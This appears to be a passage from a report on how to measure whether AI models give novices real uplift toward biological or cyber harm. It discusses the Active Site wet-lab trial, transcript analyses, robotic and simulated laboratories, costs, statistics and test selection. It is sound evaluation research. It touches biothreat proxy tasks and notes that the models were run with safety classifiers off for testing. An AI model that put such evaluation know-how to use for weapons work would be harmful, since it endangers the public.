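Nearly all the biology tests described so far ended with a written answer or a computer file, but making a biological threat means producing a physical organism with real equipment and materials. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial of whether chatbots help novices with such work. Novices with chatbots completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those with only the internet. A popular explanation was that laboratory work depends on skills nobody can learn from text. In November 2026, researchers who had reread the participants' conversations found that the chatbots had also given a lot of wrong advice.

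### What a bench adds

In the written version of the cell-culture problem, the novice only has to name the cause, but at the bench they also have to fix it. They must measure tiny volumes accurately and keep bacteria out of the flask. They must also tell sick cells from healthy ones by sight, which is hard for someone who has never seen either, and pick the right materials from a full shelf, whereas a written question would probably have named them.

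Mistakes may not show up for days. If a novice's cells die on Thursday, many things the novice did since Monday could have killed them, and a chatbot has information only about the steps the novice mentions. Slow results also limit the number of attempts. Suppose a novice has eight weeks and a 10% chance of success at each attempt. Their chance of succeeding at least once is 57% if each attempt takes one week, but only 19% if each takes four. Catching an error in advance therefore matters much more in a laboratory than on a computer, where someone can rerun a failed program within seconds.

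People who doubt that chatbots could help an amateur make a weapon often point to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people rarely write down. An expert could put some of it into words if asked, such as which step usually fails and what the failure looks like. A model may have picked up this kind in training, and the Virology Capabilities Test tries to measure it. Other tacit knowledge is skill of hand and eye, which people acquire by practising. Question sets can't capture that kind, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, their report on the Active Site trial.

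### Harmless tasks and what they leave out

Active Site's proxies were five harmless tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks were using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus that doesn't cause disease, and measuring an amount of RNA. The cells had tested negative for human pathogens, and the bacteria and RNA were also harmless.

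Active Site also kept the tasks separate. Participants produced the virus from DNA that the organisers supplied, so someone who had failed at cloning could still attempt this task. In a real project, an unnoticed error in the DNA would also spoil the next stage. Completing all the separate tasks is therefore easier than completing one connected project.

The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would first have to set one up and obtain the materials. Hong and colleagues also simplified the cloning task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, adds that the virus is generally considered simpler to make than influenza. But other conditions were harder than those an attacker would face. Participants worked alone, couldn't message anyone for help and weren't allowed to study between sessions. A real group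 could divide the work and spend a year on it.

The effect of these omissions on uplift is less clear. A model might be very useful for planning a laboratory, and leaving out that stage would then understate uplift. But advice may make little difference if the main obstacle is money or a supplier's checks on its customers. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities because every participant had a laboratory from the start.

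Even harmless tasks can produce sensitive results. The Frontier Model Forum promised in *Latest from the FMF* that independent experts in biosafety and national security would review the findings before publication. The Forum, whose members are AI developers, helped pay for the trial. It and another funder each had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say they consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it.

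### How the trial worked

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

All participants had four hours of training in using chatbots. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose among the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The control group had search engines, YouTube and read-only access to discussion forums, while firewalls blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. Four control participants later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change any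 conclusion.

For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could make as many attempts as they liked.

The scoring was blind. Participants labelled their samples with a secret code, and two couriers who had no part in the scoring mixed samples from both arms before handing them over. The scientists measuring a sample therefore couldn't tell whether its maker had used a model. Blinding was particularly important because Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial, to match what their own staff could achieve with the small amounts of DNA supplied. They did this before learning who was in which arm, so they couldn't have chosen a mark to favour either arm.

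| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| Core sequence: cell culture, cloning and virus production | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues had registered completion of the core sequence in advance as the main outcome. Five people in the control arm completed it, as did four people with models. In the computer-based biology tests by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, novices with models were far more accurate than novices without them.

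### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Nine of the 153 people succeeded, which is too few to show whether models help. The risk ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

The result is more informative in percentage points, with an interval for the difference of about −10 to +7. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around an expected rise of about 22 points, and a survey of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had forecast a rise of 15 points, from 12% to 27%. The data are hard to reconcile with either figure, but they are compatible with a rise from 6.6% to 13%, which would double the number of successful novices. The trial would therefore pass an equivalence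 test designed to rule out a 10-point rise, but not one designed to rule out a doubling.

The main outcome also depended heavily on a few able people. Four people in one arm and five in the other succeeded at both cloning and virus production. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the other, only about two in each arm would have managed both, so presumably people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. The statistician had balanced the arms between morning and afternoon sessions but not by ability, so chance could easily have given the control arm one or two more of these people.

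The evidence for a benefit is strongest in cell culture. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time (P = 0.059). The 95% interval for the gap is about −2 to 29 percentage points. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). Both P values come from tests for a benefit only, and would roughly double in tests that also allowed for harm. Participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

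After seeing how few people had completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect is positive. (The interval for the core sequence has the same upper limit by coincidence.) This estimate uses more of the data than the main outcome does, but much of the information comes from the easier tasks, so it may not describe uplift on the hard ones, which matter more for the threat.

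Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. The arm with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of them, all except the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants must pass each step of a task to reach the next, so an early lead tends to carry over. An analysis of how far each participant got, which allows for this, gives a probability of between 81% and 96% that models helped, depending on the task. Results at the halfway marks that the team had registered in advance are slightly less favourable, because the arm with models was a little behind on virus production.

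Given these results, a modest benefit is more likely than none, at least in getting started and in cell culture. It is also unlikely that the models of mid-2025 enabled many novices to complete the whole sequence.

### The first explanations

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks make models look more useful to novices than they are. Experts write the questions, using terms that a novice may not know. A novice may also fail to notice a wrong answer or to think of the right follow-up question.

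They also suggest that participants didn't use the models as well as they could have. In the arm with models, 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a flask might show something the novice hadn't thought to describe. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, similarly notes in an essay for METR (2026) that both the participants and the tools built around a model may take months to catch up with what it can do.

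Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between success and the amount of use. But the estimate is imprecise, and nobody assigned participants to heavy or light use. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

Some skills may also be easier to show than to describe. Participants in both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. As the weeks passed, participants with models increasingly thought the models had helped them less, while those in the control arm became more convinced that models would have helped.

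In the cloning task, participants needed the model to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials. Models often got these wrong. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

### What the transcripts showed

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, looks more closely at the cloning task. It combines the participants' conversations with their laboratory notebooks. Before the hands-on work, each participant had to choose pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and decide how to join them, a problem that a model could solve on a computer.

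Of the 60 people in the arm with models who asked for any materials, the original coding counted 56 as having asked for the right ones, although many of them had asked for several pieces and only some of these were correct. Under this coding, most of the failures seemed to happen at the bench, since only 12 people went on to make the correct DNA. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

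| Stage of the cloning task, arm with models | People remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | – |
| Asked for materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 27 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 4 |
| Made the correct DNA | 12 | 17 |

Thirty-one people failed because they made wrong choices. Of the 29 whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded and 17 failed at the hands-on work.

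A rough calculation suggests that bad planning and a lack of tacit skill both contributed to the low success rate. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the arm. If people had chosen no better but everyone with a workable plan had succeeded at the bench, 29 would have completed it, or 38%. Either change would have at least doubled the actual success rate of 16%.

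The 32% is probably optimistic. People who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed there even with the right pieces. Counting only the last attempt also makes it harder to separate bad choices from poor handling. Someone who began with the right pieces and failed through clumsiness may have blamed the pieces and switched to wrong ones, which the table would record as a bad choice. Someone who found the right pieces only in the final week, and had no time to practise, would count as a failure at the bench.

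### Tacit skill or bad advice

The low success rates and the small difference between the arms may have different causes. A lack of tacit skill could explain why so few people in either arm finished the harder tasks. Bad advice better explains why the models added so little, because the control arm needed the same manual skills and did about as well. The two causes can also interact, since good advice does little for someone who can't carry it out.

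The cell culture results are evidence against the view that tacit skill was the main barrier. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half the control arm succeeded without one, and models seemed to help more with this task than with others. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for it, whereas cloning required a correct analysis of particular sequences. Models appear to have helped when their advice was right, even on a task that involves a lot of handling.

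The same can't be said with confidence of virus production or RNA measurement, where low success may reflect a lack of time as much as a lack of skill. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, and RNA measurement only became available at session 23. The notebook counts cover only the arm with models. A matching count for the control arm would show whether chatbots led people to worse choices than a search engine did, or to equally bad ones.

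Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made. The older models were also much worse at handling poorly written prompts, so newer ones may depend less on the novice's skill at writing them. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift.

Better advice does not guarantee more successes, though it is reasonable to expect them. In a replay, researchers give a newer model the messages that participants wrote to an older one and grade its replies. Participants can't react to the new replies, so researchers don't know what they would have asked after the first exchange or whether they would have followed the advice. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices often did worse than the models they were consulting. More than half of the people who had a workable plan for cloning still failed.

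The rough calculation suggests that better choices could raise cloning success to 32%, which would put the arm with models at about 1.75 times the control arm's rate. That uplift would be substantial, but much smaller than a jump in the accuracy of advice might suggest. Newer models could do better if they also helped participants get started or work out why an attempt had failed, but replaying the planning step would not measure either kind of help.

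### The state of newer trials

No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, so the best evidence about novices doing laboratory work comes from models more than a year old. Hong and colleagues cite earlier hands-on studies by AISI and Anthropic, but describe such studies as rare and either short or limited to ten people or fewer. Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial, and suggests extending the method to PhD students and specialised biological software.

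The UK has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. It is meant to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It could run trials like Active Site's, but the companies paying for much of it would have an interest in the results.

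The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters think a finding of fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would correspond to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Fivefold uplift from the control arm's 6.6% would mean that about a third of novices completed the core sequence. The forecast is a judgement about risk, and the trial provides no direct evidence for it, but future evaluators can compare their results with the fivefold figure.

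A repeat would still cover only novices doing known procedures. Righetti thinks it will be much harder to test whether AI helps teams of experts with new designs, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

### Robotic laboratories

A robot can do the physical handling that many of the novices failed at. In a study by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed experiments and Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston carried them out. They aimed to lower the cost of making a fluorescent protein in a cell extract, a liquid containing the working parts of cells. Over six rounds and more than 36,000 experiments, the cost fell to $422 per gram, compared with $698 in earlier work by a team under Michael Jewett.

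In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) reports that people chose the problem and set the limits, GPT-5 worked out the details of each experiment, and robots carried it out. The biggest improvement came in the third round, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, a computer, data-analysis tools and Jewett's paper. In the same round, the team also switched to a better DNA template and improved the cell extract.

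Because so many things changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model. The team could have separated the effects by testing GPT-5's earlier recipes, with the new template and extract, against its new ones. Jewett told *Nature* that the final recipe was broadly similar to his own. GPT-5 had proposed one of his main money-saving substitutions before it could read the paper, which is some evidence that it did more than copy.

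The scale of the search also matters, since GPT-5 tested more than 29,000 different mixtures, compared with 1,231 in the earlier work. A fair control would give an ordinary optimisation program the same robots and number of experiments.

Only 2 of the 480 plates of experiments that GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws. But software checked the designs and allowed only those the robots could physically carry out, so the low error rate reflects the work of both the model and the checker. Similarly, in the robot test of o4-mini-high, a person passed error messages back to the model until its code ran.

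Someone who misuses a robotic laboratory does not need manual skill, but does need access to expensive equipment, and a company that runs experiments for customers can refuse a suspicious order. These studies are therefore more informative about well-equipped actors than about an amateur working alone.

Measures of efficiency also don't translate directly into uplift. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5's suggestions made a molecular cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. In the same year, novices with models did slightly worse at molecular cloning than the control arm. Improving the yield of a procedure that works is a different problem from getting a beginner to complete one, since a higher yield doesn't help someone who has chosen the wrong DNA.

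### Recorded and simulated experiments

Evaluators can also test laboratory judgement without a laboratory, by giving a model results from past experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI says it used raw data because scientists choose the clearest charts and images for their papers, while everyday work produces ambiguous pictures, failed experiments and conflicting observations. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues similarly object that most biology benchmarks use narrow knowledge questions, and they offer 750 research tasks written by experts.

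*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from the older LAB-Bench, tests how well an agent decides what to do after interpreting a result. Each of its 20 tasks gives the agent the records that a real laboratory had at some point and withholds what the laboratory did next. The agent must commit to a next step, which is marked against 20 to 22 criteria.

GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so their difficulty was recognising which facts mattered. A person working in a laboratory would not get that hint. The figures are the makers' own and come from one run per task, with margins of about seven points either way, so they can't show which of the top two models did better.

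The criteria follow the laboratory's decisions, which may not have been the only good ones. An agent that proposed a better experiment would lose marks, and nobody can run that experiment to check whether it is better. Cyber ranges that give credit only for listed vulnerabilities have the same weakness.

OpenAI's Bio-Probe asks models to predict experimental results, so it doesn't rely on a laboratory's judgement. According to the company's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), seven academics supplied 21 unpublished results, and the model estimates the probability that each experiment supported a given hypothesis. The model can't have read the answers online, but the set is very small. If the estimates were scored as right or wrong, random guessing would get at least 14 of the 21 right about 9% of the time.

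Recorded data can test the kind of choice that stopped 31 people in the cloning task, with a tiny fraction of the effort of a trial. But the agent can't ask for a new sample, and it never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. Both are possible in a simulated laboratory. The GPT-6.2 system card describes one from Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results, which would take weeks in a physical laboratory. The model designed the experiment and operated simulated instruments, and it had to recover from errors without further guidance.

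A simulated laboratory contains only the errors its designers thought to include, and this one simulates an advanced, well-resourced facility. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift on this test. One way to set one would be to test human teams in the same simulated facility, with and without the model.

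## What realism costs in money, time and certainty

The more closely a test resembles a real attempt at harm, the more money and time it usually takes. Evaluators have to write the tasks, set up the machines and check that everything works. They need computing, software and laboratory materials, as well as participants and experts who provide baselines. They have to keep the test from affecting outsiders, monitor it live and put it through safety and ethics review. They also have to wait for a usable result.

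The table shows which parts usually dominate. It is a judgement, since evaluators rarely publish full accounts.

| Environment | Largest cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Static question set | Building | Experts write and check every question, but asking a model the questions costs very little |
| Single cyber challenges | Running | Evaluators need many challenges, models and repeats |
| Cyber range | Building | Specialists spend months on one network |
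| Test with live internet access | Containment and oversight | Someone has to limit what the agent can reach and watch what it does |
| Human trial at a computer | People and delay | Each new model needs new participants |
| Physical laboratory | People | Participants and staff spend weeks in an equipped laboratory |

AISI spent five months on its Zero Energy range. If this took four people at $12,500 a month each, the labour would have cost $250,000.

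### An agent run of 100 million tokens

McFadyen and colleagues limited each attempt on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, to 100 million tokens. Many of those tokens are repeats, because the model rereads the conversation every time it acts. If it reads 99,000 tokens and writes 1,000 on each turn, it reaches the limit after 1,000 turns.

Providers can store the unchanged part of a conversation and charge less for rereading it, which is called caching. If h is the share of input that comes from the cache, then:

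cost = input × [h × cached price + (1 − h) × input price] + output × output price

We assume list prices of $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached tokens and $25 per million output tokens, with no extra charge for storing the text.

| Share of input from the cache | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $520 | $5,200 |
| 50% | $297 | $2,970 |
| 95% | $97 | $970 |

Caching can cut the cost of running a test by four fifths, but *Beyond Success Rate* reports that cache-miss rates varied between runs, so two evaluators could pay different amounts for the same test.

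The published figures are similar. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At the assumed prices, a run that used all 50 million would cost $260 without caching and about $48 with 95% of its input cached. Many runs probably ended well before the limit, which would explain the low average. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns per run and paid less than $1 on average for easier challenges, up to $20 for most hard ones and nearly $100 for a few.

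A single run is cheap, but an evaluation needs many. Giving ten models five attempts at each of McFadyen and colleagues' 71 capture-the-flag challenges takes 3,550 runs, which would cost $35,500 at $10 per run.

Evaluators can spend a fixed budget on longer runs or on more runs. For its published challenge results on Mythos Preview, AISI limited each run to 2.5 million tokens and averaged five runs. One run of 50 million tokens costs about as much as 20 runs at that limit. More short runs give a more precise success rate, but they can miss what a model does with more time. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

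To help choose a limit, Irregular proposes a measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the limit is too low for most attempts to succeed, falls as the limit rises, and climbs again once the extra money mostly prolongs attempts that will fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the limit at which cost per success is lowest.

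Results under that limit can still understate what a wealthy attacker could achieve. Suppose 100 attempts cost $200 at a low limit and 20 succeed, while 100 attempts cost $600 at a higher limit and 30 succeed. The higher limit doubles the cost per success from $10 to $20, but ten more attempts succeed.

Spending more on a test doesn't always reveal much more capability. *Beyond Success Rate* also tested models on investigating recorded cyberattacks, where doubling the budget for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

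These prices leave out most human work. If someone paid $50 an hour watches a 15-hour run, the monitoring costs $750, nearly eight times as much as the heavily cached run in the table. Even if that person watches five runs at once, each run's share is $150. AISI had no dedicated monitor on its runs in July 2026, so a budget based on runs like those would omit this cost.

### Two trials with people

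RAND's cyber trial had 157 participants, who could each work for up to eight hours, for a maximum of 1,256 hours in all. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, paying them would cost at most $31,400. RAND later ran AI agents on the same challenges for less than $20.

The $20 pays only for the agents' use of the models, not for building the challenges or for the researchers' time. The trial also cost more than the participants' pay. For example, one full-time coordinator, at the same assumed $12,500 a month, would cost $62,500 over five months, about twice the participants' pay.

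Active Site's laboratory trial required far more time:

153 people × 39 sessions × 4 hours = 23,868 hours

Hong and colleagues report that participants attended an average of 37 sessions, which brings the total down to about 22,600 hours. At $25 an hour, that is about $566,000, compared with $597,000 at full attendance. These figures exclude the bonus participants received for completing the trial.

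Wages are only part of the cost of a laboratory study. Active Site needed separate spaces for the two arms, and it supplied restricted laptops and phones. In the cloning task, participants could send up to eight samples a day for DNA sequencing. At an assumed $15 per sample, the full allowance would cost $120 a day, more than the $100 a participant earned for a four-hour session. The study also needed two people to carry samples, an independent statistician, and a three-person committee to decide who had followed the rules.

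### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Active Site wanted 90% power to detect a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. This type of test looks only for a benefit, and when there is none, it wrongly reports one at most 5% of the time. The usual formula for comparing two proportions is:

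n = [1.645 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 1.282 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here n is the number of people in each arm, p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with the model, and p̄ is their average. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% level and 1.282 from the 90% power.

The second column of the table uses Active Site's planned rates. The third uses a doubling of the 6.6% success rate in the trial's control arm.

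| Step | 18.8% to 40.4% | 6.6% to 13.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate, p̄ | 0.296 | 0.099 |
| First term in the brackets | 1.645 × 0.646 = 1.062 | 1.645 × 0.422 = 0.695 |
| Second term in the brackets | 1.282 × 0.627 = 0.804 | 1.282 × 0.420 = 0.538 |
| Square of their sum | 3.48 | 1.52 |
| Square of the difference in rates | 0.0467 | 0.00436 |
| People needed per arm | 75 | about 350 |

The difference to detect shrinks from 21.6 points to 6.6. The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so this change alone would multiply the number by almost 11. Because rare outcomes vary less from sample to sample, the number rises only by a factor of 4.7.

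Each participant would be paid $3,700 for 37 four-hour sessions at $25 an hour, so a trial with two arms of 350 people would pay participants about $2.6 million. Hong and colleagues switched to an exact test, which handles small numbers of successes better but requires more people than the formula gives. A standard correction raises the 350 per arm to about 380.

Active Site's trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success, given its number of participants. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

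Hong and colleagues planned their study using simulations in which 58.5% of the control arm succeeded at cloning and 42% at virus production, but the actual rates were only 18% and 12%. The main outcome required success at both tasks and at cell culture, so the errors compounded. The team had consulted experts and run pilot tests, and now suggests larger pilots.

A pilot with 20 novices could have revealed the biggest error, the assumption that 58.5% would succeed at cloning without a model. If 4 of the 20 had succeeded, the 95% interval would have run from about 6% to 44%, well below the assumed rate. Paying 20 people for the full eight weeks would cost about $74,000, which is a lot for a pilot but cheap compared with a full trial that has little chance of detecting a doubling.

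*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a revised report on interviews with 16 researchers, mentions a cheaper pilot that uses AI agents as participants. Agents might expose badly designed tasks before any person attempts them, but they can't show how often novices would succeed at a lab bench.

### Getting more information from each participant

When few people will finish a task, the evaluator can also record milestones. If 30% of the control arm would reach a milestone, detecting a doubling to 60% takes about 46 people per arm by the same formula, compared with 350 for the full sequence.

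The drawback of milestones is that people who reach them may still fail. In Active Site's cloning task, the arm with models was ahead at every step except the last. Hong and colleagues also placed their milestones fairly late, so the milestones could barely distinguish people who had made good early progress from those who had made none. A more detailed count of 22 steps could distinguish them, but the team added that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

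Testing the same people with and without the model removes much of the variation in ability. If N people would be enough for a two-arm trial, the number needed is roughly:

people needed = N × (1 − ρ) ÷ 2

Here ρ is the correlation between people's scores in the two conditions. If ρ is 0.5, a trial that would need 150 people split between two arms needs only about 38 when each person does one task in each condition. This assumes that the tasks are equally difficult and that the first doesn't affect the second.

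That last assumption rules out the method for many laboratory skills, because someone who has learned to grow cells with a model's help can't unlearn it before the control condition. The method works better with separate written questions, which Zhang and colleagues used. Adding questions makes the estimate for their ten participants more precise, but reveals much less about how other novices would do.

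Zhang and colleagues also had participants record their best answer so far, their confidence and their notes at regular intervals during each task. These records cost little extra to collect and can show when a model stops helping or starts to mislead someone. But the interruptions could change how people work, for example by prompting them to reconsider an answer they would otherwise have kept.

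Evaluators can also save time by using an easier proxy task. The longest task in Zhang and colleagues' study took up to 13 hours, while the average participant in Active Site's trial spent 148 hours, enough time for about 11 people to do the written task. However, the written task doesn't measure manual skill. And if a task is so easy that nearly everyone succeeds without the model, the trial can't show a benefit.

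### Results that age before publication

Active Site's trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues dated their paper 18 February 2026, 180 days later. Between those dates, Anthropic and OpenAI released seven of the models listed by McFadyen and colleagues. RAND finished testing people in January 2026, published the results in May, and published its retest with agents four weeks later.

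Delay weakens reassuring results more than worrying ones. If a 2025 model gives novices substantial uplift, its successors will probably do so too, unless safeguards improve. But a 2026 model may give a lot of uplift even if the 2025 model gave none. A slow trial is therefore poor at ruling out danger from current models, even if it is right about the older ones.

Control-arm results stay useful for longer, but they also become outdated as AI becomes part of ordinary tools. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose the success rate rises from 5% to 20% in the control arm and from 20% to 40% with the latest model. The uplift ratio falls from 4 to 2, even though the success rate with the model has doubled. Evaluators can guard against this by reporting both success rates and comparing the model's rate with a fixed earlier control arm as well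 as a current one.

The models being tested can also change during a long trial. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, and they added it to keep the study realistic. Only 11% of participants used it, and the team found no significant effect on the results. Keeping the original set of models would have made the treatment easier to define, but participants would then have lacked a model that real users had.

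Paskov and colleagues suggest studying staged product releases to save time and recruitment costs. If a company gives a model to some regions or groups of users first, researchers can compare them with users who don't have it yet. This works for ordinary uses, where people are already doing the task. It is much less suitable for studying weapons or cyberattacks, because nobody should release a dangerous capability to see who misuses it.

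### Secrecy, biosafety and ethics review

Safety review takes time and can make a test less realistic. An ethics board had to approve Active Site's protocol and every later change to it. One change, on the trial's second day, added a lower pass mark for pipetting because so few participants had met the original. Another committee reviewed biosafety, and the trial's advisory board had to authorise publication.

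The team also kept the tasks separate for safety, even though this reduced realism. It chose materials that would not combine into anything dangerous.

Secrecy makes results harder for outsiders to use. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees. Nine were published, four were under review, and researchers did not expect to publish the other three because of commercial or security concerns. One interviewee complained that model cards often omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project. Without these details, readers can't judge how realistic the test was.

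Keeping tasks secret also raises the cost of building tests, because separate teams have to write similar tasks. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend a shared library that several organisations would contribute to. The saving could be large, but each additional user makes a leak more likely. Evaluators could restrict access to the tasks and still publish the time limit, recruitment method and scoring rule.

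### When more realism makes the answer worse

Money spent on realism isn't available for more runs, and a small realistic test can be less accurate than a large artificial one. If bias is the amount by which a test is wrong on average, and the standard error measures how much its result varies by chance, then:

typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose a model's true success rate is 50%, but a cheap proxy test overstates it by 10 points. With 1,000 runs, the proxy's typical error is about 10 points, nearly all of it bias. A perfectly realistic test has no bias, but with ten runs its typical error is about 16 points. Increasing the realistic test to about 25 runs would reduce its error to 10 points, and 100 runs would reduce it to 5.

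On a cyber range, 25 runs could be affordable, since they would cost about $2,400 at the cached price in the earlier example. In a laboratory like Active Site's, paying 25 participants would cost more than $90,000 before any other expense. The comparison also depends on how biased the proxy is, which evaluators usually don't know. If the proxy overstates the success rate by 30 percentage points, even three realistic runs would have a smaller typical error than the proxy.

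Realism can also add noise. Human defenders differ in skill, websites change, and participants have different knowledge. On the live internet, one run can affect the next, as happened in AISI's July tests. A sealed copy would have been less realistic, but each agent would have faced the same conditions.

Evaluators who only want to know whether a new model is more capable than the last one can often use a biased test. If the test overstates both models' capabilities by 10 points, the difference between their scores is still correct. That difference will be wrong if the new model is unusually good at the artificial parts of the test, so evaluators still need to check the results occasionally against a more realistic test.

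McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on the same 398 tasks outside cybersecurity, with five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. All 23,880 runs used a common scaffold and matched budgets. No human trial could make so many comparisons under such similar conditions. Testing another model would take 3,980 more runs but no new participants.

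## Choosing a set of environments for a decision

Evaluators cannot run every kind of test on every new model, so they have to choose, and realism alone is a poor guide. An eight-week laboratory trial is wasted if the developer would add the same safeguards whatever the result, while a question set that takes an afternoon may be enough to make the decision.

### A procedure

1. State the decision and the actor. "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. "Should every customer get this model without a biology filter, given what a lone student could do with it?" is specific enough.
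2. List the steps the harm requires.
3. Find the step most likely to stop that actor.
4. Write down what each possible result will trigger.
5. Run the cheapest environment that could change the decision.
6. Move to a costlier one only if the result is still ambiguous.

The third step matters because the chance of completing a chain of necessary steps is the product of the chances of completing each one. If an actor has a 90% chance of completing the first step, 80% for the second and 5% for the last, the chance of completing all three is 3.6%. A model that makes the first step certain raises this to only 4%, but one that raises the last step to 50% raises it to 36%, so evaluators should test the last step first.

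Different actors struggle most with different steps. OpenAI assumes that a novice trying to create a known biological threat will mainly lack laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, so it tests models on those. For an expert trying to create a new threat, it looks at creative ideas and biological design. If the experts choosing which step to test pick the wrong one, even a well-run test will measure the wrong ability, so it is worth asking a second group to look for ways an actor could get around the chosen step.

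Before they see any results, evaluators should decide what action each possible result would lead to, because it is easy to find reasons afterwards why a worrying score doesn't count. Doing this also exposes useless tests. If every possible result would lead to the same action, the test can't affect the decision, however realistic it is.

### Why failing tells more than passing

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model could get a novice past some obstacle. They give it an easy question set that 98% of models with this ability would pass, and so would 70% of models without it. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 such models.

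| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 200 models with the ability | 196 | 4 |
| 800 models without it | 560 | 240 |
| Chance that a model with this result has the ability | 26% | 1.6% |

Failing the test cuts the probability from 20% to under 2%, so the evaluator can stop after a clear failure. The evaluator learns little from a pass, which raises the probability only to 26%.

This depends on good elicitation. If a poor scaffold lowered the pass rates to 70% and 50%, a model that failed would still have a 13% chance of having the ability, so the evaluator would have ruled out very little.

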